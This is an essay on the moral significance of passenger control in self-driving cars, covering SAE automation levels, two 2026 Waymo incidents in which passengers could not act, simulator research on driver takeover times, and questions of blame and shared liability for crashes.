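# The Moral Significance of Passenger Agency in Autonomous Vehicles

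## What it means for a passenger to have control

A self-driving car uses software to drive for all or part of a trip. The people inside may have a steering wheel within reach, a button that stops the car, or only a screen showing the route. Passenger agency is a rider's ability to make decisions about the trip and have the car act on them, including decisions to stop the car or get out.

Automation tends to reduce a passenger's control over the vehicle, and philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that a person who can no longer steer or brake has lost something of moral worth, even if the trip ends safely. Others think automation frees people from a dangerous chore, and point to the deaths that human driving causes every year. The dispute is also about blame. It seems unfair to blame passengers for a crash they could not have prevented, but hard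 to excuse a passenger who could have prevented it and did nothing.

The common phrase "autonomous vehicle" is a little confusing. In ethics, personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own reasons. No car on the road does this, so "automated" is more accurate. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for engineers, avoids "autonomous" partly because even the most advanced systems run on algorithms and follow their users' commands.

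### Who has to be ready to drive

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, a person does all the driving. Level 1 software handles either the steering or the speed, and Level 2 software handles both while a person watches the road and takes over when needed. At Level 3, the software does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the person may look away but must drive again when alerted. Level 4 software also handles its own failures by bringing the car to a stable stop, but it works only within set limits, such as one city or fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits. The difference between Levels 3 and 4 matters most here, because up to Level 3 someone, normally in the driver's seat, must be ready to drive, while from Level 4 nobody in the car needs to be.

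In the same vocabulary, a passenger is a user of the car "who has no role in the operation of that vehicle". Whether someone is a passenger depends on what the system is designed to need from them, not on where they sit or how they behave. Someone behind the wheel of a car with Level 4 motorway software is a driver on the way to the motorway, a passenger on it and a driver again at the exit. If they are asleep when the exit comes, the car stops by itself. A person who nods off while using Level 3 software is still the one who is supposed to respond. SAE International means these roles as technical descriptions, not legal ones. But if a design relies on somebody being ready, it is easy to think that this person has a duty to intervene, meaning a moral or legal duty to watch for danger and act to prevent a crash.

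### One taxi trip, three kinds of control

A passenger who has no role in operating the car may still control other parts of the trip. SAE International strongly discourages using the word "control" without qualification, because "does not have control" can wrongly suggest the loss of all human authority. In 1985, the traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's numbered levels of automation. Operational control is working the pedals and the wheel, including split-second corrections. Tactical control is choosing speed and manoeuvres, such as when to overtake, turn or stop. Strategic control is choosing the trip, including its destination, route and vehicle.

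Take a ride in the rain from a city's main railway station to a hospital three miles away.

| | Taxi driver | Taxi passenger | Robotaxi passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Usually picks the road | Decides to go, names the hospital, may ask for a particular road | Decides to go and enters the hospital; software usually picks the road |
| Tactical | Decides speed, lanes and stops | Can ask the driver to slow down or pull over | At most, can request a stop |
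| Operational | Works the wheel and pedals | None | None |

The bottom row is the same for both passengers, since neither has a steering wheel. Anyone who objects to robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) on that ground has to explain why the objection does not also apply to ordinary taxis. The real difference, in the middle row, is that an ordinary taxi has a human driver. A passenger who feels sick, or who sees the driver getting too close to a lorry, can say so. The driver may ignore the remark, so this is only a power to ask, but drivers understand reasons that no designer anticipated.

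The control a robotaxi passenger has depends on the car's design. SAE International describes cars without driver controls in which passengers may be able to demand a stop, for example by pulling an emergency lever. The car then pulls onto the hard shoulder, if there is one, or stops in its path. Some tactical control may belong to a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, rather than to the passenger. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops before a large object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to carry on.

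A passenger with a steering wheel may still have little control. Up to Level 3, the software has to hand over control as soon as the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5 it may delay, and the standard gives sensible reasons for doing so, such as when the car is halfway round a tight bend or travelling in a convoy with gaps too small for a human driver to manage. Designers may also rule out takeovers (a person resuming driving from the software) altogether to reduce the risk of a crash.

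Strategic control can erode too, even if the passenger still chooses the destination, because a company running a fleet may automate the timing and the route to suit its own purposes. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) mentions a rider who wants to avoid certain roads to protect their privacy. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) works through the ethics of an imaginary robotaxi service and notes that a passenger alone at night may not want the car to stop and collect a drunken stag party. Both riders want the car to take account of something that matters to them, though neither wants to drive.

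### Four reasons why the loss might matter

People object to losing different kinds of control, so evidence that refutes one objection may not refute another.

Control may have intrinsic value, meaning that it is worth having for its own sake. Santoni de Sio and Fossa come close to this view when they describe steering, accelerating and braking as ways of expressing one's inner self, and driving style as a display of moral attitudes, such as care for vulnerable road users or the lack of it. If control has intrinsic value, a trip without it is worse for the rider than an otherwise identical trip with it. To test this, one has to hold results such as safety, speed and comfort fixed and see whether any loss remains. If people stop minding the lack of control once they are sure the car is safe, that suggests they wanted control for its instrumental value, for what it brings about. This evidence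 would not be conclusive, because people can fail to notice that they have lost something worth having. The ordinary taxi is also a problem for the intrinsic view, because hardly anyone thinks a person suffers a moral loss by sitting in the back. Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the taxi passenger chose the back seat, but this moves the value from control to the choice of whether to have it.

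The argument for control as a safeguard is that riders who can intervene will prevent more harm when the software fails than they cause by intervening wrongly. For example, a rider who grabs the wheel to avoid an empty bag may cause a crash that the software would have avoided. Porter and colleagues want people near a malfunctioning robotaxi to be able to stop it or get out of its way, but say this requires enough time, knowledge and skill, and controls within reach. Where a manual override is impossible, they want the car to stop safely by itself. Evidence that riders lack the time or skill would defeat the argument for giving them a steering wheel, but it might not defeat the argument for a stop button, which requires much less of both. Better software weakens both arguments because it leaves fewer failures for riders to correct without making riders' own mistakes rarer.

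Control may also be a condition of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Fossa treat people as responsible agents to the extent that they can exercise their freedom. The corresponding claim about cars is that a person answers for what a car does only so far as they could have made it do otherwise. On this view, a passenger who loses control can escape blame for a crash, and everyone else must find another person to answer for it. Advocates of meaningful human control need not look for that person inside the car. They require that a system respond to relevant human reasons and that its conduct be traceable to a person who understands it and can answer for it.

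A little control may be worse for the passenger than none. Porter and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for events over which they had limited control, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision. They suggest that a robotaxi in trouble should stop safely before handing control to its occupants or a remote operator. A case of someone rightly blamed who never had any control would refute the claim that responsibility requires control. An owner who skipped a brake repair and a rider who sent the car out into a flood are the obvious candidates, but they do not quite fit. Neither could influence the final seconds, but both had made an earlier choice that they could have made differently. So the claim holds if earlier choices count, but then "I could not reach the brake" is no longer a complete excuse.

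Finally, control can be a way of consenting to risk. A driver who pulls out to overtake thereby accepts the danger, and a passenger who could get out but stays accepts it too, though less explicitly. In the robotaxi example, Porter and colleagues ask that the people affected have the information and opportunity to agree to the car's use or opt out. On a demanding version of this view, imposing risk on riders is acceptable only if they can refuse it before the trip and withdraw during it. Air travel is strong evidence against requiring that riders can withdraw during the trip. Airline passengers agree once, at the gate, and cannot leave in mid-flight, yet few people think the airline wrongs them. The requirement that riders can refuse beforehand is harder to give up, although Porter and colleagues would let trustworthy regulators consent for people who cannot practically be asked.

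The rider's consent covers only the rider. A trip also imposes third-party risk on people who did not choose it, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Porter and colleagues argue that no group should bear risk from an autonomous vehicle service without benefiting from it, and they name pedestrians as a group that could be in this position. A passenger's power to override the software may add to the danger for people in the street.

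These reasons can support different conclusions about the same piece of equipment. An emergency button may work well as a safeguard and as a way to withdraw consent, but it gives passengers little room to express themselves. A steering wheel that nobody could use in time protects no one, but it may still leave somebody to blame.

### Feeling in control, and giving control up

A person has actual control when what the car does depends on what the person decides. Felt control is the person's sense of having actual control. Porter and colleagues' conditions for effective intervention (time, knowledge, skill and reachable controls) are a reasonable way to tell the two apart. A supervisor with both hands on the wheel may feel fully in charge but need more time to react than an emergency allows. A passenger may sit beside a working stop button without knowing what it is for.

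A passenger can also decide something without exercising judgement about it. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares American policy on weapons and cars, and quotes the United States delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve every strike the machine recommends exercises little if any judgement over the use of force. The same could happen to a motorist who taps "confirm" at each lane change the software proposes. The tap decides whether the car changes lanes, so the motorist has actual control, but their own reasons play no part in the decision.

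Firlej and Taeihagh separate direct control, such as a person's power to override the machine, from indirect control, which they describe as the level of trust one can have in the system's performance. A robotaxi could satisfy a demand for indirect control while its passenger controlled nothing. Good testing may give the passenger excellent grounds for confidence in the car without giving them any say in where it stops.

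A false sense of control does not protect passengers, and it harms those who rely on it. After a crash, it can leave them feeling guilty about something they could not have prevented. It also undermines consent, because a rider who boards wrongly believing that the stop button works at once has agreed to a smaller risk than the one they are taking. Even if control is good in itself, turning a dummy steering wheel expresses nothing about the passenger. Passengers' feelings still matter, because fear is unpleasant however safe the car is. But a company could relieve that fear with a calmer ride and a better screen, without letting the passenger decide anything more.

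Losing control also differs from giving it up. Santoni de Sio and Fossa grant that not every handover of a driving task threatens personal autonomy. Someone who takes a taxi in order to read on the way uses strategic control to give up the other two kinds, and still governs their own life. Their example of a more troubling case is a speed control system that a driver cannot override even in an emergency. The two cases differ in whether the person chose the arrangement, knew what it involved and had a real alternative.

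The controls available to a passenger do not show whether that passenger chose to give up the rest. Suppose one rider picks a robotaxi from a rank full of ordinary taxis, another takes it because the ordinary taxis have gone out of business, and a third is a child whose parents booked the ride. All three have the same control over the car, but only the first has clearly given up the rest by choice. Even that choice may have limits. A person who agrees to let software handle the traffic between the station and the hospital has probably accepted a short wait before they can take the wheel on a tight bend. It is much less clear that they have agreed to stay in the car when they have an urgent reason to get out.

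## Two robotaxi rides in which the passengers could not act

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. In 2026, one of its cars sped up when its passengers wanted it to stop, and another stood still when its passengers wanted it to go. Both cars had a driver's seat, but the passengers could not use it.

### What a Waymo rider can do

According to the safety plan in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's taxi regulator in January, riders can use the car's screen to start the trip, lock the doors, call support staff and ask the car to pull over. They can also change the destination during the trip. Support staff typically answer calls within 60 seconds. When a rider presses "Pull over", the car announces that it is looking for a safe spot. The button does not control the brakes, and the software picks the spot by weighing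 parking law, free kerb space, other traffic and the rider's comfort.

On its help page *In-car features*, Waymo invites riders to use the screens, seats and windows but declares all other controls off-limits, including those that drive the car. In Michon's terms, riders have a good deal of strategic control, can make a few tactical requests and have no operational control.

Waymo has separate staff for talking to passengers and for helping the car. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) describes remote staff who watch live video from the car's cameras and answer questions from the software, such as which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close. They can propose a path, but the software decides whether to take it. In very limited circumstances, another team can move a car remotely at very low speed over a very short distance, for example from a freeway lane onto the shoulder.

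### Through the cones on Highway 101

On 18 May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. About five minutes along Highway 101, they reached roadworks where lanes were closing and traffic was merging. In posts on X that the motoring site Guessing Headlights reproduced, Slade wrote that "a remote operator or something" had just come on and told them to keep their seatbelts on. The announcement may have been an ordinary seatbelt reminder, which Waymo's support staff sometimes give over the speakers, so it does not establish that anyone was guiding the car.

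The car failed to merge, drove through the cones into the closed lane and accelerated. In CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*, Slade put its speed at 70 miles an hour and said it accelerated for about 20 seconds. Ahead were warning lights, construction signs and what the couple took to be lorries. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), Slade recalled that a highway patrol car gave chase while someone shouted "Stop Waymo". The Waymo then left the freeway and pulled over on a residential street. A support agent came on the line, said the experience had seemed stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey. They said no, and Slade took an Uber home.

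"We felt completely helpless," Slade told CBS News. They could not jump into the driver's seat or open the door, and "no one was picking up", which suggests they tried to call support. Slade did not mention the "Pull over" button in either interview or those posts. He recalled thinking, just before the car sped up, that it was about to pull over and that they would be safe.

Seven Waymos made the same mistake that day, driving between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator. In April, six had driven past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix, and Waymo had then restricted freeway driving until it had put some precautions in place. It restricted freeway driving again after the May incidents, and in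 June it recalled the software in all 3,871 cars that could drive themselves on freeways. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, the safety researcher Koopman counts Slade's ride among the seven and argues that Waymo had already made the same error with flooded roads and stopped school buses: it kept operating after a quick fix failed.

The June repair also failed. Waymo resumed freeway rides on 25 June, but on 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it to slow it down (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard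 to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

Waymo announced another recall within days. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from closures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but it was still working on the repair when it announced the recall on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The ban will remain until the company convinces the DMV that it has fixed the problem.

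### Would a control have helped Slade?

At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.4 miles in 20 seconds. A support line that typically answers within 60 seconds is little use in an emergency that short. The "Pull over" button would have reached the software immediately, but the same software would have chosen where to stop. Waymo told the regulator that its cars entered work zones because the software failed to recognise them, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If the software failed to recognise a closed lane full of machinery, it might also have stopped the car there.

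An emergency lever that braked at once would have avoided this problem, but it would have left the couple sitting in a live work zone, possibly in the path of a lorry, with a patrol car close behind. But a stationary car is much less dangerous to road workers than one doing 70, and the police evidently wanted it to stop. Whether stopping would have been worse than going on depends on how hard the car would have braked and what was behind it, and Slade was in a poor position to judge either.

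A command to slow down looks more useful than either. It would have given everyone more time, and the car could still have left by the next exit. A taxi passenger can say "slow down" in a second, but Waymo does not list such a command among its rider controls. Waymo's repair is some evidence that slowing down would have helped. In an update to the recall filing, which NHTSA published in July, Waymo said the new software reduces speed when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone.

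Still, every rider would have a new button on every trip, so one bad ride is not enough to justify adding it. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week. If riders braked needlessly on one trip in 10,000, that would make at least 50 needless stops a week, compared with 13 work-zone incursions in the April and May incidents that led to the recall. Most of those stops would happen on city streets, where they would usually do little harm, but a sudden stop on a freeway can kill someone in the car behind. Letting frightened passengers slow the car modestly would be much safer than letting them stop it.

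### A man in front of the car

In January, four months before Slade's ride, Doug Fulop and two other passengers were going home in a Waymo after a night out in San Francisco. A man crossed the street in front of the car, came back and began screaming. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car and yelled that he wanted to kill the passengers for giving money to a robot. Griffith reported the attack in the New York Times, in *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack*, based on Fulop's account and a police report that supported it.

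The car did not move, because Waymo's cars stop when a person is close by. The passengers called 911 and Waymo's support line. The company told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. Getting out and running seemed unsafe, since the man was trying to open the doors. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. He moved far enough away for the car to leave, and the police arrived shortly afterwards.

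The passengers more or less followed Waymo's instructions. On its emergency help page, Waymo tells riders who feel threatened to call 911 and warns that the car may remain stationary until the police arrive. The other rider controls offered little help, since "Pull over" is useless in a car that has already stopped, and so is a new destination if the car will not set off. Min (2026) reports that a Waymo cannot continue its journey with a door ajar, so opening one might have made things worse for anyone left inside. In its safety plan of 28 January, Waymo describes a button that lets riders sound the horn at people outside, but lists it as a new feature, so Fulop's party may not have had it. It is also unclear whether a horn would have scared the man off or enraged him further.

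The remaining option is a command to drive away. Griffith may be right that a taxi driver would simply have done so, but pulling away while a man grips the bodywork could drag him or run over his foot. The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* raises the question of whether a robotaxi may endanger an attacker to protect its passengers, given that the law sometimes allows a person to use force in self-defence.

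There is a good case that it may. The attacker created the danger and could have ended the risk to himself by stepping back, whereas the passengers had no safe way out. But a drunk rider who mistakes a beggar for a robber could also use a drive-off command. A reader commented under the Autopian article that someone with a stolen phone could use one to turn a car into a weapon. Force in self-defence is also normally justified only when it is necessary, and in this case the windows held, although nobody inside could be sure that they would.

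A more limited command would avoid much of this difficulty. A car with cameras all round could creep forward at walking pace whenever the space ahead was empty and stop if somebody stepped into it. Fulop said the man kept switching between windows, so he was probably beside the car for some of those six minutes, with the road ahead clear. Waymo refused to move the car with anyone "nearby", even if they were not in the way. Creeping forward would still pose some risk to the attacker's feet. But Waymo already lets its staff move cars slowly over short distances in other circumstances, so its refusal seems to have been at least partly a matter of policy.

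The policy of always stopping for a person also lets anyone hold a car in place, a drawback that does not show up in any single decision to stay put. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* reports that on 9 May two men stopped a Waymo in San Francisco and smashed it up with a passenger inside. In November a man in Denver was trapping Waymos and throwing eggs at them, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Attackers cannot be as sure what a human driver will do, which probably deters some people. Waymo called the attack on Fulop's car a rare occurrence, and protecting pedestrians every day may be worth a few frightening nights, but passengers go through those nights for the pedestrians' benefit.

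### Bus, taxi and aeroplane passengers

A sceptic could say that none of this is new, since people in buses, taxis and aeroplanes cannot reach the controls either. If lack of control were a moral problem in itself, millions of ordinary journeys would have that problem every day. On that view, it would be odd for Slade to go home in an Uber, where he had no more access to the brake than before.

This objection defeats the claim that Slade was wronged simply because he could not drive. But passengers can speak to an Uber driver, who sees the danger, is also exposed to it, and is accountable for what happens. Technology can replace some of these advantages better than others.

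Being able to speak to the driver matters most when the passenger knows something the driver does not. Airline passengers can only pass a message through the cabin crew, but they seldom have anything to tell the pilot about flying. Slade, however, could see from the back seat that the car was in the wrong lane. Remote staff can partly replace a driver as someone to speak to, but Slade could not reach anyone in time. Fulop's party got through, and Waymo says its staff stayed on the phone with them, but the staff would not move the car.

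Faster answers would help in some emergencies. California's new rules give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from emergency services, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, but even that would have been too slow for Slade. The newsletter Changing Lanes compares remote assistance to a taxi driver radioing dispatch when unsure what to do. This fairly describes the help the car gets, but the driver in this case is software, and the only human is at dispatch. A human taxi driver can ignore dispatch because a passenger is screaming. For a Waymo to do something similar, its software would have to respond to the passenger, and a "slow down" command would be a start.

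Remote staff can watch and rewind live video, and they sometimes notice trouble before anyone calls. Fortune (2025) reported that when a woman gave birth in a Waymo in December 2025, support staff detected "unusual activity", called to check on her and alerted 911. But somebody has to be watching the right car at the right moment, and the software has to handle the situation until then. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo followed a traffic officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Since the June recall, Waymo has made more remote assistance available to cars that enter freeway work zones, which should reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

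Remote workers do not share the passengers' danger. A taxi driver heading for a lorry at 70 miles an hour has a strong reason to brake because their own life is at risk, and a pilot in trouble has a similar incentive. But a driver's interests can differ from the passenger's. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, another rider whom Griffith interviewed, was in a Waymo in Los Angeles when five men on e-bikes surrounded it and demanded that he open up. He was glad there was no driver, because a driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. People also ride in automatic lifts without wanting an operator on board to share the risk. Shared danger seems valuable mainly because it makes drivers careful, and a company can have other reasons to be careful, such as the threat of losing its permit.

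Accountability is harder to assess. When the patrol car chased Slade's Waymo, nobody was at the wheel to obey, explain or take a ticket. California now lets police cite the company instead. This is in one way an improvement, because a recall can change thousands of cars at once, while fining a taxi driver corrects one driver at most. But the recall filing gave the cause as a fault in the software's priorities and did not name anyone who had chosen them. Advocates of meaningful human control would want to know who understood that the car might behave like this and allowed it on the freeway. A company can answer that question without having a driver in the car, if it keeps good records and a regulator insists.

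The sceptic is right that passengers can do without the pedals, and probably also without a driver who shares their danger. It is less reasonable to ask them to do without a person or system that will respond when they can see the car making a mistake. A bus or taxi driver usually provides that response, but Waymo did not on these two rides.

### Fear and helplessness

Slade thought he and his fiancée were going to die. A month later he had taken only one more Waymo ride and described "a bit of PTSD". Fear like this is a harm, as it would be in a taxi with a reckless driver. It can also be out of proportion to the danger, as it often is when a flight hits turbulence. An airline that flies carefully through turbulence may frighten its passengers without wronging them.

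A passenger can be helpless without being afraid. Sorman-Nilsson could not make the car move, but he felt safe behind its locked doors and was reassured that its cameras were recording the men. Two men blocked Amina Green's Waymo in 2024. She felt "like a sitting duck" but still concluded that Waymo was safer than ride-hailing services, where drivers had watched videos at the wheel or made her uncomfortable. If Slade had slept through the roadworks, he would not have been terrified, but he would have been in the same danger and even less able to respond. Any complaint he has about the danger, or about having no way to respond to it, should therefore not depend on how frightened he was.

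A passenger's helplessness is a wrong only if someone owed them a way to act, or a person to act for them, and failed to provide it. Slade has a reasonable claim of this kind. People who open a Waymo account agree to ride without a driver in a car they cannot drive themselves, but it is a stretch to treat that as consent to a fault that had already sent six cars into closed work zones in April. Waymo had taken precautions since then and may have believed they were enough, but it relied on them without giving passengers a quick way to report that they had failed. The three free rides it offered Slade, worth up to $40 each, may be some compensation for a bad evening, but they do not give passengers a way to report a failure.

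Fulop's claim is more difficult, because whatever Waymo did would have put somebody at risk. Waymo did not obviously wrong its passengers by refusing to run a man over to spare them six minutes of terror. It would have wronged them if there was a safe way to move the car and it refused to look for one, which is quite likely under a rule against moving whenever anyone is nearby. Fulop said that he would avoid Waymo at night unless it changed its policy of not intervening when a hostile person threatens riders. Meeting that demand would not require giving passengers any more control over the car, because Waymo could let a trained person working remotely decide when it was safe to pull away.

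## Tests of whether people can take over in time

Slade and Fulop rode in cars with a steering wheel they were not allowed to use. Whether using it would have helped depends on how well people drive when they take over at short notice. Researchers have tested this since at least 2000, mostly in simulators. Their results also matter for blame, because it is hard to defend a duty to intervene that people cannot carry out.

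### A takeover in the simulator

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) analysed how 113 licensed drivers aged 20 to 60 coped in a simulated Level 3 car. After some practice with the system, each driver let the car follow another vehicle at 110 km/h (68 mph) while they read a text on a side screen. The text stopped after about six minutes. Two seconds later, the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary one, and an alert prompted the driver to take over. The car would reach the obstacle in eight seconds, and two faster cars were approaching in the overtaking lane.

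Drivers could pull out between the two fast cars, slow down and pull out behind both, or brake to a stop. Fifty of the 113 hit something, usually the first fast car. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 had stopped or slowed sharply. The researchers chose the scenario because an earlier version had divided drivers fairly evenly into those who crashed and those who did not, so the 44% crash rate does not show how often takeovers fail on real roads. The rate may leave out some failed takeovers, because the researchers excluded five people for technical problems or improper manoeuvres, which included losing control and not responding at all.

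Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the alert or the appearance of the hazard to the driver's first deliberate action. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that this action is generally turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover separately, by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close the car comes to a collision and whether it crashes.

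### How long people take

The largest synthesis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds, while looking at a hands-free screen added only 0.29. People with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer than alert people with nothing else to do, although few studies tested this. Practice made drivers a full second faster by their second takeover.

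Drivers also took over more slowly when they had more time. The slowest average in the meta-analysis, 19.79 seconds, came from a trial with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people use spare time to check their mirrors and settle into position, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. In *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis (2025) found that shorter takeover times were associated with harsher braking and swerving, and with moderately more crashes, probably partly because emergencies make people react both quickly and roughly.

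Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that distracted drivers still understand the traffic around them poorly after that long, and the studies they tabulate recommend warnings ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. Much longer warnings add little safety, and drivers may mistake them for false alarms. In the tabulated studies, drivers given the recommended warning had an average of six seconds left after they first touched the controls, more than twice the time they took to touch them.

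At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second, so during an average takeover of 2.72 seconds it travels 85 metres before the driver does anything. Zhang and colleagues found an average of 3.61 seconds for people holding a device, or 113 metres. Hard braking on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, then takes another 70 metres. An eight-second warning gives the driver 250 metres, so even the average driver holding a device could stop with more than 60 metres to spare. It is therefore probable that most of the drivers who crashed in Schnebelen and colleagues' trial had room to stop, and that their mistake was in deciding what to do. Slade's 20 seconds would likewise have been more than enough for a competent driver sitting at the wheel.

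Average takeover times can be misleading, because crashes tend to involve the slowest people. Zhang and colleagues note that the reported means leave out participants who never responded, which makes drivers look quicker than they are. Simulators may make them look slower, since nobody in them is in real danger. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars, but manufacturers supplied those figures and the drivers were probably staff whose job was to watch the road.

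Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on ordinary roads by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 software. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the software switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the smallest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. The drivers did not necessarily make things worse, because brakes take time to work and the software might have done no better. About three-quarters of these conflicts were over within five seconds. But a driver who takes over with almost no time left may be too late, however quickly they react.

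### Watching for failures that seldom come

In most of these trials, an alert prompts the driver to act. Level 2 software can fail without an alert, so the supervisor has to notice the failure before responding. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in a simulator by having the software steer 24 drivers towards a motorcyclist without warning. The drivers felt less in control when the steering resisted their corrections. But they had an advantage over real supervisors, because the researchers had told them to expect unsafe behaviour and each drive lasted under two minutes.

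Over longer drives, people's attention fades. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), participants watched for hazards from a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They detected fewer as the drive went on, reacted more slowly and found the watching stressful. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports a follow-up in which 60 licensed drivers had to spot vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. Their accuracy dropped by 7 to 21 percent over 40 minutes, and even in the first ten minutes they caught at best about 88 percent of the hazards.

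The psychologist Hancock objects that laboratories create this decline in vigilance by giving people an artificial monitoring task. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the field, replies that similar lapses occur in surveillance and military monitoring. The simulator studies alone cannot settle the matter, but supervising a real car is probably harder in one respect, because hazards that the software misses are much rarer on the road than in a 40-minute test. The supervisor in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, had the job of watching for such rare hazards.

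The effect of an automated drive's length on the takeover itself is less clear. Zhang and colleagues left drive length out of their analysis because so many studies had not recorded it.

### Blaming people who could not have helped

In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) ask whether the user of a self-driving car should have a duty to intervene. They assume the car crashes less often than an average human driver.

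The argument for a duty to keep watch rests on the good it might do. If self-driving cars reduced accidents by 15% and watchful users could lower the death rate by another 15%, then users ought to watch. But the duty would cover only dangers that a user could reasonably be expected to foresee and react to in time.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that users could take over in time. A passenger can see that a human driver is tired or angry, but software gives no such signs before it makes a mistake. Staying attentive would also be hard because accidents are rare. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and a safer car might go 2 million. At that rate, someone who travels 15,000 kilometres a year would have to stay alert for more than 130 years to encounter one such accident. They leave the question to experiments.

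Finally, when the state holds someone responsible for a death through inattention, it tells the public that this person could have prevented the death and failed to. If the person never had a real chance to prevent it, the accusation is false. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin call this defamation and consider it especially serious when it carries the state's authority. They conclude that a duty to intervene may suit the early years of self-driving cars but becomes indefensible once people can no longer intervene effectively.

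Experiments since then suggest that people usually respond when a clear alert gives them enough time, so a duty to answer an alert is fairly reasonable. A duty to catch silent failures after an hour of uneventful driving is much less reasonable. Some cases in between are harder to judge. More than half of Schnebelen and colleagues' drivers avoided a collision, which shows that the task was possible, but some of the others may have done their best. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin excuse people when the average driver would have had no real chance, but this excuse does not cover a driver who fails at something most others can manage.

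One could reply that the supervisor's real fault comes before the crash. A supervisor who watches a film has broken a promise, whether or not the car crashes. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument is compatible with this view, since the charge of watching a film would be true. To blame the supervisor for the death as well, the state would need good reason to think that a person watching the road would have prevented it.

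Another reply is that people who cannot stay alert should not agree to supervise a car, but they may not know that they can't. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) analysed interviews with Tesla users, some of whom felt safe because they believed they could override the car quickly. The interviews did not test whether they could. George and colleagues add that some companies advertise their cars as capable of autonomous driving while relying on the driver to step in. It would be harsh to blame drivers for confidence that the seller encouraged.

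### Sharing the cost

Somebody has to pay for the injuries even if nobody in the car is to blame. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think it is fair to ask users to pay, because they choose to travel in a way that puts others at risk. Since all users of well-maintained self-driving cars impose much the same risk, they should share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps according to mileage. If a million users had 100 crashes a year between them, and each crash cost £1 million, every user would pay £100 a year. Paying would not imply that they had done anything wrong.

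The alternative is to hold each user personally responsible for whatever their own car does. In the example, 100 people would then answer for £1 million each, although they had behaved exactly like the other 999,900. Defenders can say we already treat human drivers this way. If two people drive too fast and a child runs out in front of one of them, we blame that driver far more than the other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends such judgements as cases of moral luck, but only where the driver has done something wrong. A careful driver who hits a child will feel terrible but has no reason to blame themselves.

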